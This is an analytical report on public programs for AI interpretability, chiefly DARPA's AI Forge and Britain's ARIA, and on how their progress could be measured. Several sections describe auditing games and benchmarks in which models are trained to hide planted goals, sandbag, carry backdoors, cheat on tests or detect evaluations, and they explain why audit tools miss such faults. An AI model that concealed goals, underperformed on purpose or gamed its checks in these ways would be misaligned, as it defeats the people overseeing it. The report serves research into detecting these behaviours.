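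So far, the institute has contributed more to interpretability than ARIA has. It has published negative results, corrected an earlier study and released models that others use to test their methods. ARIA's program was never meant to produce such results. Its main tools are still in development, and the program is due to finish at the end of 2027.

The institute's test models could be more useful if it kept some of them private. Anyone who downloads the released models can also read what each one was trained to hide, so those models can't serve as a sequestered test. The institute could train new models to hide different things and run outside teams' detectors on them itself, as NIST did for IARPA.

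## AI Forge, the American program launched in 2026

AI Forge involves AI companies more closely than DARPA's and IARPA's earlier programs did. Eight companies helped choose its research problems, and DARPA wants the industry to provide university teams with expertise, models and computing power. DARPA developed the program with the National Science Foundation and worked closely with the AI center at NIST. Matthew Marge manages the program. AI Forge opened to universities in June 2026 and has not yet published research results.

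### From one sentence to fifteen challenges

AI Forge's three subjects, interpretability, control of AI systems and resistance to attack, come from a single sentence in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. In January 2026 the program held a workshop for eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. DARPA, which does not name the companies, reports that the participants agreed on the most important problems and that the organizers also talked to the people who wrote the plan.

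On June 1, DARPA published 15 challenges, five for each subject, and gave universities three weeks to describe what they could contribute. Nearly 130 responded, which DARPA takes as proof of urgent demand for the program. The responses show wide interest, but they didn't commit the universities to anything.

Marge works in DARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office, which shares its name with the office that funded Speech Understanding Research in the 1970s. In DARPA's launch statement, Marge argues that companies have the largest models and the most computing power, while universities do deep research and train the next generation, so some risky projects are hard for either to do alone. Erwin Gianchandani of NSF adds that the intelligence agencies can supply practical uses for the research.

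NIST's center was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation when the program began. It has since been renamed, and NIST's web page under the new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes two roles that may conflict. The center evaluates commercial AI systems under voluntary agreements with their developers, and it is also the industry's main contact in the government.

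### The five interpretability challenges

DARPA aims for "operational interpretability", by which it means tools that help people on a mission anticipate a model's failures and decide when to step in.

The first challenge is to identify which parts of a model cause its decisions. DARPA observes that many current methods show only that some feature mattered. It wants operators to know which internal mechanism produced a decision, how that mechanism will behave under stress, and how it changes while the model is in use. Suppose a model that inspects aerial photographs mistakes a crane for a missile launcher. A saliency map might highlight the crane's arm. A causal explanation would identify the internal activity that led from the arm to the wrong answer, and researchers could test it by suppressing that activity to see whether the mistake disappears. They should also be able to use the explanation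 to predict which other vehicles the model will misidentify. DARPA hopes that the same tools could extract new ideas from models trained on scientific data.

AI agents can also fail after a long series of steps that each looked harmless. An agent that orders spare parts for an air base might start ordering the wrong ones after three weeks because of a misleading message it received on the second day. The second challenge is to work out how investigators could find such a cause without access to the model's internals, and to develop tools that monitor the agent and keep records that investigators can verify.

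An obvious method is to replay the agent's work with one message removed and see whether the failure still occurs. For 1,000 messages, that takes 1,000 replays. But if either of two messages was enough to cause the failure, removing just one won't prevent it, and investigators would have to try almost 500,000 pairs. An agent may also act differently each time it runs, so investigators might have to repeat each replay many times.

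The third challenge is to automate explanations. Experts cannot analyze every model one at a time, so DARPA wants systems that explain a model's behavior to people in different jobs and that handle images, sound and sensor data as well as text. It also wants continuous checks on the explanations, because false ones would be a new source of error. These checks are the hard part. Heap and colleagues showed that the usual score for automatic feature labels often fails to distinguish trained networks from random ones.

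The fourth challenge is to explain why an agent took a whole series of actions, rather than why a model produced one output. DARPA wants operators to be able to trace how an agent sets goals, makes plans, uses tools and updates its memory. One idea is to collect behavioral "fingerprints" of common failures so that operators can recognize them. Another is to trace odd behavior back to a particular part of the agent's training. Ordinary software can log the tools an agent uses and the notes it saves, and operators could answer many of their questions from a good log. But they can't tell from a log whether the agent actually followed the plan it wrote down, and interpretability could help them find out.

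The fifth challenge is to find ways for people to evaluate AI systems that are better than them at scientific research. A computer can verify a proof and another laboratory can repeat an experiment, but it is harder to judge whether a hypothesis is worth pursuing. DARPA wants methods that combine expert opinions with those of AI judges, and tests of whether the judges are reliable. This is mostly separate from interpretability, since people can check many results without knowing how the model reached them.

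### Goals without numbers

Each challenge has a driving question, some background and a goal, but no numerical target. For example, DARPA wants operators to predict a model's behavior accurately but does not say how often they may be wrong. The January workshop produced no figures like those used in planning earlier programs. The experts bargained over the size of the vocabulary before DARPA's first speech program, and IARPA gave the TrojAI teams a score to beat.

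This is reasonable in a document meant to attract proposals. If DARPA chose a number too early, it could choose the wrong one, and each team can propose its own tests. But if every team does so, the council that judges them will struggle to compare their results, as happened in DARPA's Explainable AI program.

DARPA requires rigorous benchmarks that reflect real missions, but none of the five interpretability challenges involves working out how to measure whether an explanation is correct. One of the challenges on resistance to attack, by contrast, is entirely about credible metrics and benchmarks. Interpretability needs such a challenge more, because researchers can usually tell whether an attack on a model has worked but often can't tell whether an explanation is right.

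DARPA also put hidden backdoors among the challenges on resistance to attack, which makes sense because attackers plant them. But this placement may keep the interpretability teams from working on the best-tested problem available to them, since TrojAI had shown that backdoors give examiners a known right answer.

### A new agenda every six months

DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months. The first revision reduced them from 15 to nine for the second round, according to *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, a page by GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website. Interpretability went from five challenges to two, which are to predict failures as they emerge and to establish what caused them. The evaluation of AI scientists moved to a new, fourth research area, AI assurance. Automated explanations and agents no longer have their own interpretability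 challenges, though teams may be able to study both under the remaining two.

The new list is easier to turn into tests. A warning that a system is about to fail can be wrong, so an examiner can count the failures a method predicted, the failures it missed and its false alarms, and measure how much time each warning gave the operator. The headings still include no targets for these measures.

Frequent revision suits a field where plans quickly go out of date, as ARIA's did. A five-year agenda written in 2026 would probably include some questions that were no longer worth studying by 2028.

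If AI Forge changes its questions twice a year, a team on a twelve-month project will see about two revisions, and its problem may have left the agenda before it finishes. Changing the questions also makes progress harder to measure. DARPA's speech evaluations could show improvement from year to year because the teams faced similar tasks each time. Without similar tasks, it will be difficult to tell whether AI Forge's teams in 2028 are better at interpretability than its teams in 2026 or are working on easier problems.

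### How a university wins an award

The nonprofit Riverside Research administers the program. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes how it works. Universities first join a forum, which is also meant to include companies and government agencies. When a round opens, Riverside Research sends the universities a solicitation, and those interested reply with an abstract of up to five pages. A Governing Council reads the abstracts, invites some teams to present their ideas at a Pitch Day and then chooses the winners. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winner. Each winning team works for twelve months and demonstrates its results to the council at the end. Rounds are due about every six months, and universities that lose can try again.

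DARPA has used pitch days before. In December 2024, it heard 77 presentations on combining AI with biotechnology and funded 42 of the projects, 29 of them from teams new to the agency. It also showed that it could sign agreements the same day. AI Forge will probably be slower because of the subcontracts, but speed is still a priority. In *AI Forge Program* (2026), its June request for information from universities, DARPA asked whether they had ever signed such a contract within 30 days of selection.

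Each university may submit only one abstract per round, and it must address a single challenge. With 129 institutions in the forum, the council could have received at most 129 abstracts in the first round, or fewer than nine per challenge on average. This limit keeps the council's job manageable, but it also leaves some of the selection to universities. A university with two strong groups has to hold one back, although its researchers may join teams led by other universities. The members listed by GovSignals include Purdue, Carnegie Mellon and Oregon State, three universities that worked on earlier programs. Stanford, where most of the work on AxBench took place, is missing.

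Each project has one lead investigator, who must spend at least 20% of their time on it. The lead and any co-leads must be US citizens or permanent residents. Other foreign researchers may take part, even as technical leads, but they need government approval before the pitch stage. National laboratories may not participate.

Teams are supposed to release their work under a permissive open-source license, which lets anyone, including AI companies, use and change it. DARPA told universities unwilling to share their intellectual property not to respond. The rule is one of the best parts of the design because outsiders will be able to check the tools and compare them with simpler methods, as university researchers did with DeepMind's published autoencoders.

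### Money and first results

In June, DARPA expected to make several awards a year, each worth between $750,000 and $3 million or more. For the first round, the organizers limited each project to $1.5 million, including salaries and overhead. If a university adds 50% to its direct costs for overhead, a full award leaves $1 million for research. Teams estimate their computing needs outside the main budget, so an award may be worth more than its dollar amount. The $1.5 million limit is within the range David Gunning expected for each Explainable AI team per year, but those teams had about four years.

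DARPA has closed the first round to applicants but has not announced the winners or a total budget. Five to ten awards a year at the first round's limit would cost $7.5 million to $15 million, plus computing. GovSignals counts no active projects or published outcomes on the program's website, so for now people can judge AI Forge only by its design. The program promised a schedule for the next round on October 23.

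### What a year is long enough for

Twelve months is enough time to compare an existing method with strong baselines, reproduce a company's result on open models, or build test models with known flaws. Such work settled much of the argument over sparse autoencoders, and few people are paid to do it. A year could also be enough to turn a promising technique into software that others can run.

A one-year project is a poor fit for some of DARPA's goals. The first challenge seeks a broadly applicable causal science of model behavior, which no team will produce in a year. A year also leaves little time to learn from a disappointing experiment and try again, as the Oregon State researchers did in the Explainable AI program. AI Forge's published rules explain how a rejected university can reapply, but don't describe a way to extend a project that is going well.

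Short awards let DARPA try more ideas. Suppose a one-year project has a 10% chance of an important result. Four independent projects would then have about a 34% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34). The same money could support one team for four years, which would be better for a problem that almost nobody could solve in one year but that a good team would have an even chance of solving in four.

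A short award also affects who applies. A professor who has to hire a researcher and learn a new field could spend half the year doing so. A doctoral student needs about five years of support, so a professor can't safely take one on with a one-year grant. The teams best placed to deliver in twelve months already have staff and some early results, and they might have done much of the work without DARPA. Popp and colleagues found that ARPA-E's grants moved scientists toward new subjects, but a one-year award may be too short to do that. A professor who expected to win several awards in a row would have more reason to change direction.

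### A council in place of a manager

In AI Forge's published process, the Governing Council makes the choices that the ARPA model usually leaves to a program manager. GovSignals names 13 government sponsors, including IARPA, the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and Cyber Command, but does not list the council's members or explain how they reach a decision. Marge may have more influence than the process suggests. DARPA wrote in its launch statement that representatives of universities, industry and government would together "fund, guide, and manage" the projects.

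A council is likely to be more cautious than a program manager. If two members of a seven-member council think a proposal is brilliant and the other five have doubts, the council will reject it, although either of the two could have funded it as a program manager. ARPA-E's managers could back such uncertain proposals, and that freedom is the main difference between an agency of this kind and a grant panel. AI Forge must also satisfy many sponsors, which could weaken its control over its own direction, a problem the Homeland Security version of DARPA also had.

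Shared control has advantages too. If the council includes the agencies that would use the tools, a successful project will have a possible customer from the start, which many research programs lack. A council can also outlast its members, which makes the program less dependent on managers with short appointments. It is also less likely to stake a program on one person's forecast, the way ARIA did with Dalrymple's.

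The council may find it harder to supervise projects than to choose them. The published process has no review between the award and the demonstration, although DARPA's own list of questions for new programs includes midway tests as well as final ones. The program may hold informal reviews. If it doesn't, a team that fails early will continue until its money runs out. That would waste less in a one-year project than in a four-year one, but nobody would move the money to a team that is doing better.

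Ending with a demonstration is a more serious weakness. A team that picks its own examples can make a method look impressive even if it fails on everything else, and AI Forge has no independent examiner like the one in TrojAI. NIST's AI center seems the obvious candidate, since it already evaluates AI systems and looks for backdoors in foreign ones. But its duties also include defending American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, which could make it a less impartial judge of American companies' products.

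### The companies' part in the program

Companies know which methods they have tried and abandoned. If they share this, university teams can avoid repeating unpublished failures. Companies can also identify problems that appear only in the largest models, which academics rarely get to study. DARPA wants companies to provide access to such models, but the first round offers cloud credits for computing and model use. These credits usually cover a model's answers but not access to its internal activity, which the first challenge requires.

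The companies could also keep developing and using the results after the program ends. DARPA hopes AI Forge will reduce the risk of this research enough for companies to invest in it themselves. An open-source tool that a company builds into its own safety checks would reach far more users than one that stays in a university laboratory.

But DARPA's argument that companies neglect these problems is doubtful for several of the challenges. Any company that sells AI agents needs to know why they fail hours into a task, and its customers will ask. Companies also have good reason to automate explanations and to check the conclusions of their AI systems that do science. AI Forge would add more if it concentrated on methods that let outsiders examine a model without relying on its developer.

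The agenda also omits an independent check of the companies' own claims about interpretability. DARPA has not published what each participant asked for in January, so it is unclear whether the companies influenced this omission. The second challenge excludes access to a model's internals, which spares companies from revealing them. The restriction may also reflect the fact that a military buyer will often have no such access.

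DARPA is also offering companies influence over how others will judge their systems. Its program page invites them to help "shape the verification infrastructure" for the next generation of AI. The government needs their expertise, but a company that helps design a test can favor one that its own models will pass. Company representatives may also help review the universities' proposals. DARPA told universities in June that it would share their responses with the forum's outside advisers, who could include staff of AI companies. A researcher who hopes to show that a company's safety method doesn't work might hesitate to describe the idea to that company.

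Finally, the program could meet its own goals without improving interpretability. Its stated hypothesis is that this research can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies, and DARPA intends to measure success partly by whether the program creates a lasting partnership between government and industry. Counting new users would not show whether agencies adopted AI faster because they understood it better or because a convincing explanation reassured them.

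## How the cases defined their problem and measured progress

The seven cases asked very different questions, and examiners could look up the right answer to only some of them.

| Case | Question | Known right answer? | Measure | How it could mislead | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA speech programs | What did the speaker say? | Yes, a transcript | Semantic error, later word error rate | An easy grammar or a familiar test lowers the error rate | Dispute over a vague target, then steady progress on common tests |
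| ARPA-E | Can a risky energy technology work? | In part, since engineers can measure performance | Project milestones, patents, later funding | Managers may pick companies that would succeed anyway | Twice the patents of similar start-ups, for unclear reasons |
| DARPA's XAI | Do explanations help users? | Only for the user's task | Understanding, trust, task performance | Users may like an unfaithful explanation | Users liked explanations but often did little better with them |
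| IARPA's TrojAI | Does this model have a backdoor? | Yes, planted | Cross-entropy, later AUROC | Detectors may fit one way of building models | Good detection within rounds, weak transfer and repair |
| Sparse autoencoders | Which concepts does a model use? | No | Reconstruction, interpretability scores | Random networks can score well too | Simpler methods usually won |
| Britain's ARIA and AI Security Institute | Can AI prove a system safe? Is a model hiding something? | A checkable proof for ARIA, planted secrets for the institute | Demonstrations, detection accuracy | The proof may rest on a wrong model of the world, and planted secrets may be unrealistic | ARIA changed course, and the institute published failures |
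| AI Forge | Can operators predict and explain failures? | Not yet defined | Final demonstration, no numerical target | Teams can choose flattering examples | No results yet |

Examiners who knew the answers could show that a method had failed even if its results looked convincing. An interpretability program has to create its own tests with known answers. It could ask teams to recover something examiners planted in a model, predict what a model will do with new inputs, detect a fault before ordinary tests do, or repair a fault without side effects.

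### Recovering a known mechanism

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) set out a common test for methods that locate computations inside language models. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has five models and four tasks, including two-digit arithmetic and grade-school science questions. Researchers develop their methods on public data, and the organizers score the results on a private test set.

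In one part of the benchmark, a method has to find a model's circuit for a task, meaning the few components and connections that do most of the work. Examiners leave the circuit alone and replace all other activity with what the model would produce for a different question. They then calculate

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing)),

where *m* is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the answer for the other question, and "nothing" means that they replaced all the activity. Suppose *m* is 10 for the whole model, −10 with everything replaced and 6 with only the circuit intact. The faithfulness is then 16/20, or 0.8. A circuit that included the whole model would score a perfect 1, so the benchmark combines results for circuits of ten different sizes.

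Nobody knows the true circuits of four of the models. The researchers trained the fifth to use a circuit they had chosen, so they could check whether a method picked out the right connections. The best method scored an AUROC of 0.81. Another method, which measures the effect of each connection exactly, found circuits that matched the behavior of GPT-2 Small almost perfectly. But on the model with the known circuit its AUROC was 0.28, worse than the 0.44 of random choices. A program that only measured how well circuits matched the behavior of models whose circuits are unknown might have missed this failure. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran the exact method, which is slow, on too few examples, or that it goes wrong by testing connections one at a time.

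The benchmark also tests specific guesses about how a model works. When a model adds 17 and 25, it may carry a one. A researcher proposes which internal features store the carry, then copies their values from a run on 30 + 47, which needs no carry, into the run on 17 + 25. If the guess is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

On easy science questions, a method trained on labeled examples located the answer in the Gemma 2 model well enough to produce the expected change 88% of the time, averaged over layers. The figure was 82% for selected neurons and 70% for selected autoencoder features. For the carry when adding numbers, all three scored between 31% and 33% in the same model. The low scores could mean that the methods missed the carry or that the model adds numbers some other way.

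A research workshop opened the benchmark to competitors in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that only four teams entered, with ten methods between them. The teams made real gains. In a task about cities, for example, the average score for isolating a city's country inside Llama 3.1 rose from 58% to 70%. But Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible methods can find almost any feature, including ones the model doesn't have. The teams also left many combinations of model and task untested. A government program could pay more teams to enter and require each to test every combination.

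### Auditing games

The British sandbagging exercise was an auditing game, and it followed one that Anthropic ran in 2025. Anthropic's model had the goal of exploiting the automatic system that scored its answers, and it had learned to conceal this goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered the goal.

The teams' success does not show how much interpretability contributed, because they had several techniques, including sparse autoencoders, and searching the training data was a strong alternative. The game also did not measure false alarms well. Taylor and colleagues contrast it with their own sandbagging exercise, whose organizers could include models that were not sandbagging but were designed to look as if they were. People who have learned the answer cannot play again, so researchers cannot rerun the game to compare tools.

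AuditBench solves this last problem by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. It contains 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favoring Russia's interests. The researchers trained the models not to confess. After investigating a model, the agent makes ten guesses about the planted behavior and succeeds if any is right.

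With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without examining the model's internal activity. It used another AI model to write many opening passages and showed the agent how the target model continued them. Tools that used internal activity raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but even on these models the best tools that didn't use it did better. Steering a model toward honesty cut the agent's success to 22.3% overall, because it often produced false reports of faults that the agent wasted time investigating.

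Sparse autoencoders did help in one case. For one version of a model that was selectively hostile to AI regulation, the agent found the behavior in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with autoencoder features, but two tools that needed no access to the model's internals found it in 15 of 16.

AuditBench also shows why examiners should test a tool together with its user. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder revealed features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A test of the tool alone would have counted those features as a success. The rule of ten guesses is generous in another way, since it doesn't penalize the nine that may be wrong, though in a real audit each wrong guess could waste days of engineers' work.

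### Predicting what a model will do

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. A rule might depend on whether oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. They showed an AI agent ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and tested how well it predicted the model's decisions in 90 other cases.

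Some of the models gave honest explanations of their decisions, some were not trained to explain them, and some confidently cited the wrong rule. When the explanations were honest, asking the model for its reasons worked at least as well as any tool. When they were missing or false, gradient-based methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably improve it. Zhong and colleagues point out that many evaluations never check whether examiners could have learned the same thing by asking the model. Without that check, a program might pay for a tool that provides no more information than the model's own answers.

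These rules were artificial, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for behavior that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts and had an AI agent investigate the surprising answers. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of two inputs, "max" and "min", had evidently caused the error, which appeared only once in 30 attempts after the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

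Each investigation produces test questions with measured answers. The examiner describes a change to the prompt and asks a second AI agent whether the model's behavior will change substantially. The change counts as effective if it moved the frequency of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the frequency moved by 15 points or less. The agent can read the original conversation, and in some tests it can also use an interpretability tool.

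None of the three tools tested improved the agent's predictions. One was the sparse autoencoder, and the two newer ones describe a model's internal activity in ordinary language. The result held with agents from three companies, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night looking for better prompts and settings. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never the connection between them. One tool's outputs explicitly stated cause and effect for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered. Several of the researchers had helped build the two newer tools, which makes the negative result more convincing.

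A large limitation of the test, which Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody needs a tool to answer its questions, because anyone who can run the model can make the change and see what happens. They argue that a tool that fails this test deserves less trust on questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognized that it was being tested. The test also excluded interventions on the model's internal activity, because these come too close to running the experiment, so it provides little evidence about methods that depend on them.

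Prediction has a great advantage as a milestone because examiners can score it without knowing how the model works. But nobody knows the highest possible score, because some changes in behavior may be unpredictable without running the model. A target such as "90% correct" could therefore be impossible to reach. Requiring predictions made with the tool to beat those of someone who only reads the conversation would at least measure what the tool adds.

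### Early detection and repair

A method could also be judged by whether it finds a fault before ordinary testing does. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition based on a version of this test. A method receives a difficult math problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem, such as new side lengths for a triangle. It must then predict whether the model will still solve most of the altered problems. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In early trials with one model, a classifier trained on the model's internal activity was right 58% of the time, and another that used the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69%.

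For math problems, the obvious baseline would be for examiners to generate the altered versions and run the model on them. Early detection is more useful when testing is slow, expensive or dangerous. A program could give the same model and budget to two groups, one of ordinary testers and one with interpretability tools, and record when each group found each fault.

The faults would have to be hard enough for ordinary testers to miss some. Before their main sandbagging exercise, Taylor and colleagues held a 40-hour practice game with simpler models. The examiners mostly succeeded in that game by reading answers and changing prompts, but those methods failed when the other team tried seriously to hide the faults. A program that used only the practice models would have given interpretability tools little room to show an advantage.

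Repair is easier to define but hard to verify. A program that changed nothing still got a respectable combined score in TrojAI, so examiners should report separately how much of the fault remains and how much ability the model has lost. Taylor and colleagues did not allow their innocent models to lose more than five percentage points on any test, and a repair milestone could set a similar limit. Examiners should compare repairs against ordinary retraining, which restored the sandbagging models' full performance. They should also test variations of the planted trigger, because a repair might block one phrase but leave the model vulnerable to a similar one.

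### What a ten-point lead costs to prove

Suppose a program requires a new method to find planted faults more often than a baseline does. The method finds the fault in 70 of 100 models, and the baseline finds it in 60 of another 100. The 95% margin of error on the method's score is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.09,

or about 9 percentage points, and the baseline's margin is slightly larger. Even if the method really is ten points better, a test of this size would give a statistically significant result only about a third of the time. A manager who ended every project that failed it would usually be ending a project that worked.

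To detect the difference 80% of the time, the program needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 350

models for each method, or 700 in total. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of success.

The program can use fewer models by testing both methods on the same ones. Only models on which the methods disagree then affect the comparison. Suppose that the method finds the fault and the baseline misses it in 15% of all models, and the reverse happens in 5%. About 155 models, shared by both methods, are then enough. If success with one method is unrelated to success with the other, the program needs about 360 shared models, which is about half of the 700 needed when each method is tested on separate models. Štefánik and colleagues plan to compare the final entries on shared models.

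These figures hold only if each model is a separate piece of evidence. The math competition's roughly 240 planned test cases come from 30 problems and at least eight models, so many will share a problem or a model. AuditBench ran its agent 16 times on each model, for 896 attempts per tool. The repetition makes the result for each model more accurate but doesn't add to the 14 planted behaviors. A tool that detects flattery in one version of a model will often detect it in another.

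If people do the audits, their time is the largest expense. The British examiners spent 240 hours on five models, or 48 hours per model. At that rate, auditing 350 models with one method would take 16,800 hours, more than eight years of full-time work for one person. Assuming $100 an hour, that work would cost about $1.7 million, more than the limit for an entire project in AI Forge's first round.

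Automated investigations are far cheaper. Karvonen and colleagues spent $1 to $2 on each of theirs, so 350 would cost at most $700, although each one explained a single behavior and was much simpler than a full audit. Examiners also have to build the models. To plant a behavior, AuditBench trained a model on either 6,000 conversations or 40,000 invented documents, then trained it further not to confess. Examiners then have to confirm that each model has its intended fault, and TrojAI's examiners left out more models than they used.

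A program can avoid much of this work by deciding how large an improvement it needs to detect. If a method must find 80% of faults against the baseline's 60%, about 80 models per method are enough. Small differences between methods matter less to a program that aims for large advances. To look for large advances, human teams could study a few difficult models in depth while automated agents audit the rest.

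### Planted faults and natural ones

The tools that failed to predict natural behavior in the study by Karvonen and colleagues had worked in earlier tests with planted faults. They attribute the earlier success to training a model narrowly on one odd behavior, which leaves unusual activity even where the behavior is irrelevant. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, for example, the word may show up in its internal activity during unrelated conversations, so a tool only has to detect something that doesn't belong. A natural mistake, such as the misread program, comes from something in the prompt itself, so there is no out-of-place activity to detect.

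The way examiners plant a fault also affects how easily tools can find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the models showed each quirk about equally often. Four interpretability methods still gave very different results depending on the training. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into the model's original training, which is closer to how natural faults arise. They were even harder to find when a new model learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers.

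AuditBench reported a similar result on much larger models. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A company or laboratory could therefore get impressive results by choosing how to train the test models, without changing its tools.

Zhong and colleagues defend tests with planted faults by arguing that methods that fail on simple artificial rules are unlikely to solve harder real problems. This is reasonable if planted faults are always easier to find than real ones, but Taylor and colleagues suggest that some may be harder. They directly trained their models to underperform, without any reasoning about it, whereas a model that developed the habit naturally might reveal its plan in its written reasoning. Failing to find a planted fault is therefore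 a reason to doubt a method, but it doesn't prove that the method is useless.

Researchers have started to measure how realistic test models are. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking whether a test model's internal activity and written reasoning look natural, and training such models to satisfy several criteria at once. This should remove some obvious giveaways. However, examiners can only compare a test model with faults they already know about, and a model that satisfies every criterion can still differ from a natural failure in important ways.

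A program could protect itself by having several laboratories plant faults with different methods and keeping some of those methods secret from the teams. It could also test tools on both planted faults and natural behavior like the examples Karvonen and colleagues collected. If a tool did well on planted faults but badly on natural behavior, its users would at least know to rely on it for detecting tampering but not for explaining ordinary mistakes.

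### Early targets or free inquiry

A program that adopted milestones like these from the start would be taking a side in a dispute among interpretability researchers. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team describes moving away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" of whole networks. The team now works on problems it considers important for safety and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are stand-ins for those problems that researchers can score today. It tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading a model's written reasoning, and develops new ones only when those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supports this approach with Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that recognized when it was being tested. In that work, simple steering was more effective than complex methods.

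*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by Leo Gao of OpenAI, defends the older goal of fully understanding neural networks. Gao argues that this would make it much easier to work out what is really going on in a model. Gao also thinks claims that the approach is dead are exaggerated, because researchers keep finding simpler circuits that faithfully describe what a network does.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging research by proxy tasks, because doing so selects for whatever improves the metric, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. For example, the gradient methods in Zhong and colleagues' study improved predictions by a few points. A program could spend years raising that gain to ten points without learning how a model represents a goal or a plan.

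A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* goes further, arguing that researchers can hardly ever foresee how the most important discoveries will be useful. The commenter asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them.

The comparison is a good reason not to ask researchers to list the applications of their work in advance, but a weaker reason not to test that work. Newton could not have foreseen most uses of his mechanics, yet Edmond Halley used it to predict the return of a comet. A theory of how neural networks work should also predict something that people could not have predicted without it. But testing a prediction can take longer than any program manager could wait. Halley's comet returned in 1758, more than 70 years after Newton published his theory.

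DeepMind's team does leave some room for curiosity. It recommends that exploratory projects start in a setting likely to be useful, have a time limit, and end with a proxy task to check the findings. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* also seeks a middle way, and agrees with the pragmatists that research needs grounding in actual behavior and data.

The pragmatic approach is better suited to a government program with deadlines, while Gao's is better suited to long-term grants. The program could publish its test early, spend the first six months running simple baselines, and only then decide how much a new method must improve on them. Teams would know from the start what kind of evidence they had to produce, and the program would avoid setting a target before anyone had agreed on the test, as DARPA did for speech in 1971.

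### Models change faster than programs

IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019, the same month that OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Reese and colleagues write that the program could start work on large language models only after Meta released LLaMA in February 2023. Its first round on these models came in its last year. Nobody could have planned those rounds in 2019, and a program that kept strictly to its original milestones would have spent its last years refining detectors for image classifiers.

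The models used in interpretability benchmarks are also smaller than the most capable models. The largest model in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark has 8 billion parameters, and Szablewski and colleagues used models with about 1 billion. Zhong and colleagues chose the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, partly because researchers had already built interpretability tools for it. Small models make experiments with hundreds of examples practical, but a method that works on them may fail on a model that plans, uses tools or detects tests. In its agenda for AI Forge, DARPA warns that capable agents can detect a test environment and exploit a fixed benchmark.

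A long program can stay current by keeping its question and scoring rules and replacing the models. The question "Does this model have a planted fault?" made sense for an image classifier in 2020 and still makes sense for an AI agent. Automation makes it easier to replace the models. Sheshadri and colleagues used their methods to produce a second set of test models from Alibaba's Qwen 3, and Karvonen and colleagues can investigate any model they can run repeatedly.

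But results from different years are then hard to compare, as with AI Forge's changing questions. Suppose a team's detector finds 70% of the faults in the 2027 models, and its next version finds 65% of those in the 2028 models. If examiners also run the old detector on the 2028 models and it finds only 40%, they can see that the team has made progress. They can run this test only if they keep working copies of old detectors, as NIST's containers allowed, and if the software can adapt to a new model without its developers' help.

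## People, pay and access to models

A program needs a manager who can tell good work from bad, teams who can do the work, and models worth studying. AI companies compete with the government for these people and own the most capable models.

### What DARPA can offer a manager

Federal law lets DARPA fill up to 140 posts without following the usual civil service rules. The U.S. Code section *Personnel management authority to attract experts in science, engineering, and certain other disciplines* limits each appointment to four years, which the director can extend by up to two more. The Congressional Research Service counted about 100 program managers at DARPA, so 140 posts are enough.

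The director can pay these employees up to 150% of the Vice President's compensation. The Vice President's official salary is a little under $300,000, so the ceiling is about $435,000, though pay freezes have often kept the amount actually paid lower. Until Congress changed the law in December 2024, only five of these DARPA posts could pay more than the Vice President earned.

A company can add shares to a salary and give researchers far more resources. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, at list prices. At that rate, a year of 250 working days comes to $600,000, more than DARPA could pay the person running a program.

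Some people take government jobs anyway. Adam Russell has worked for IARPA and DARPA, helped set up a health research agency on the same model, and helped set up the AI center at NIST. He now runs a new program at NSF. Interviewed by Ruiz (2026) in *A New Model for Science Funding*, Russell jokes that people who found government institutions have "all the stress and none of the risk of becoming a tech billionaire". He says he returned each time because someone had a compelling vision. The job of program manager also offers influence that few company researchers have, because a program manager can pay rival laboratories to work on one problem.

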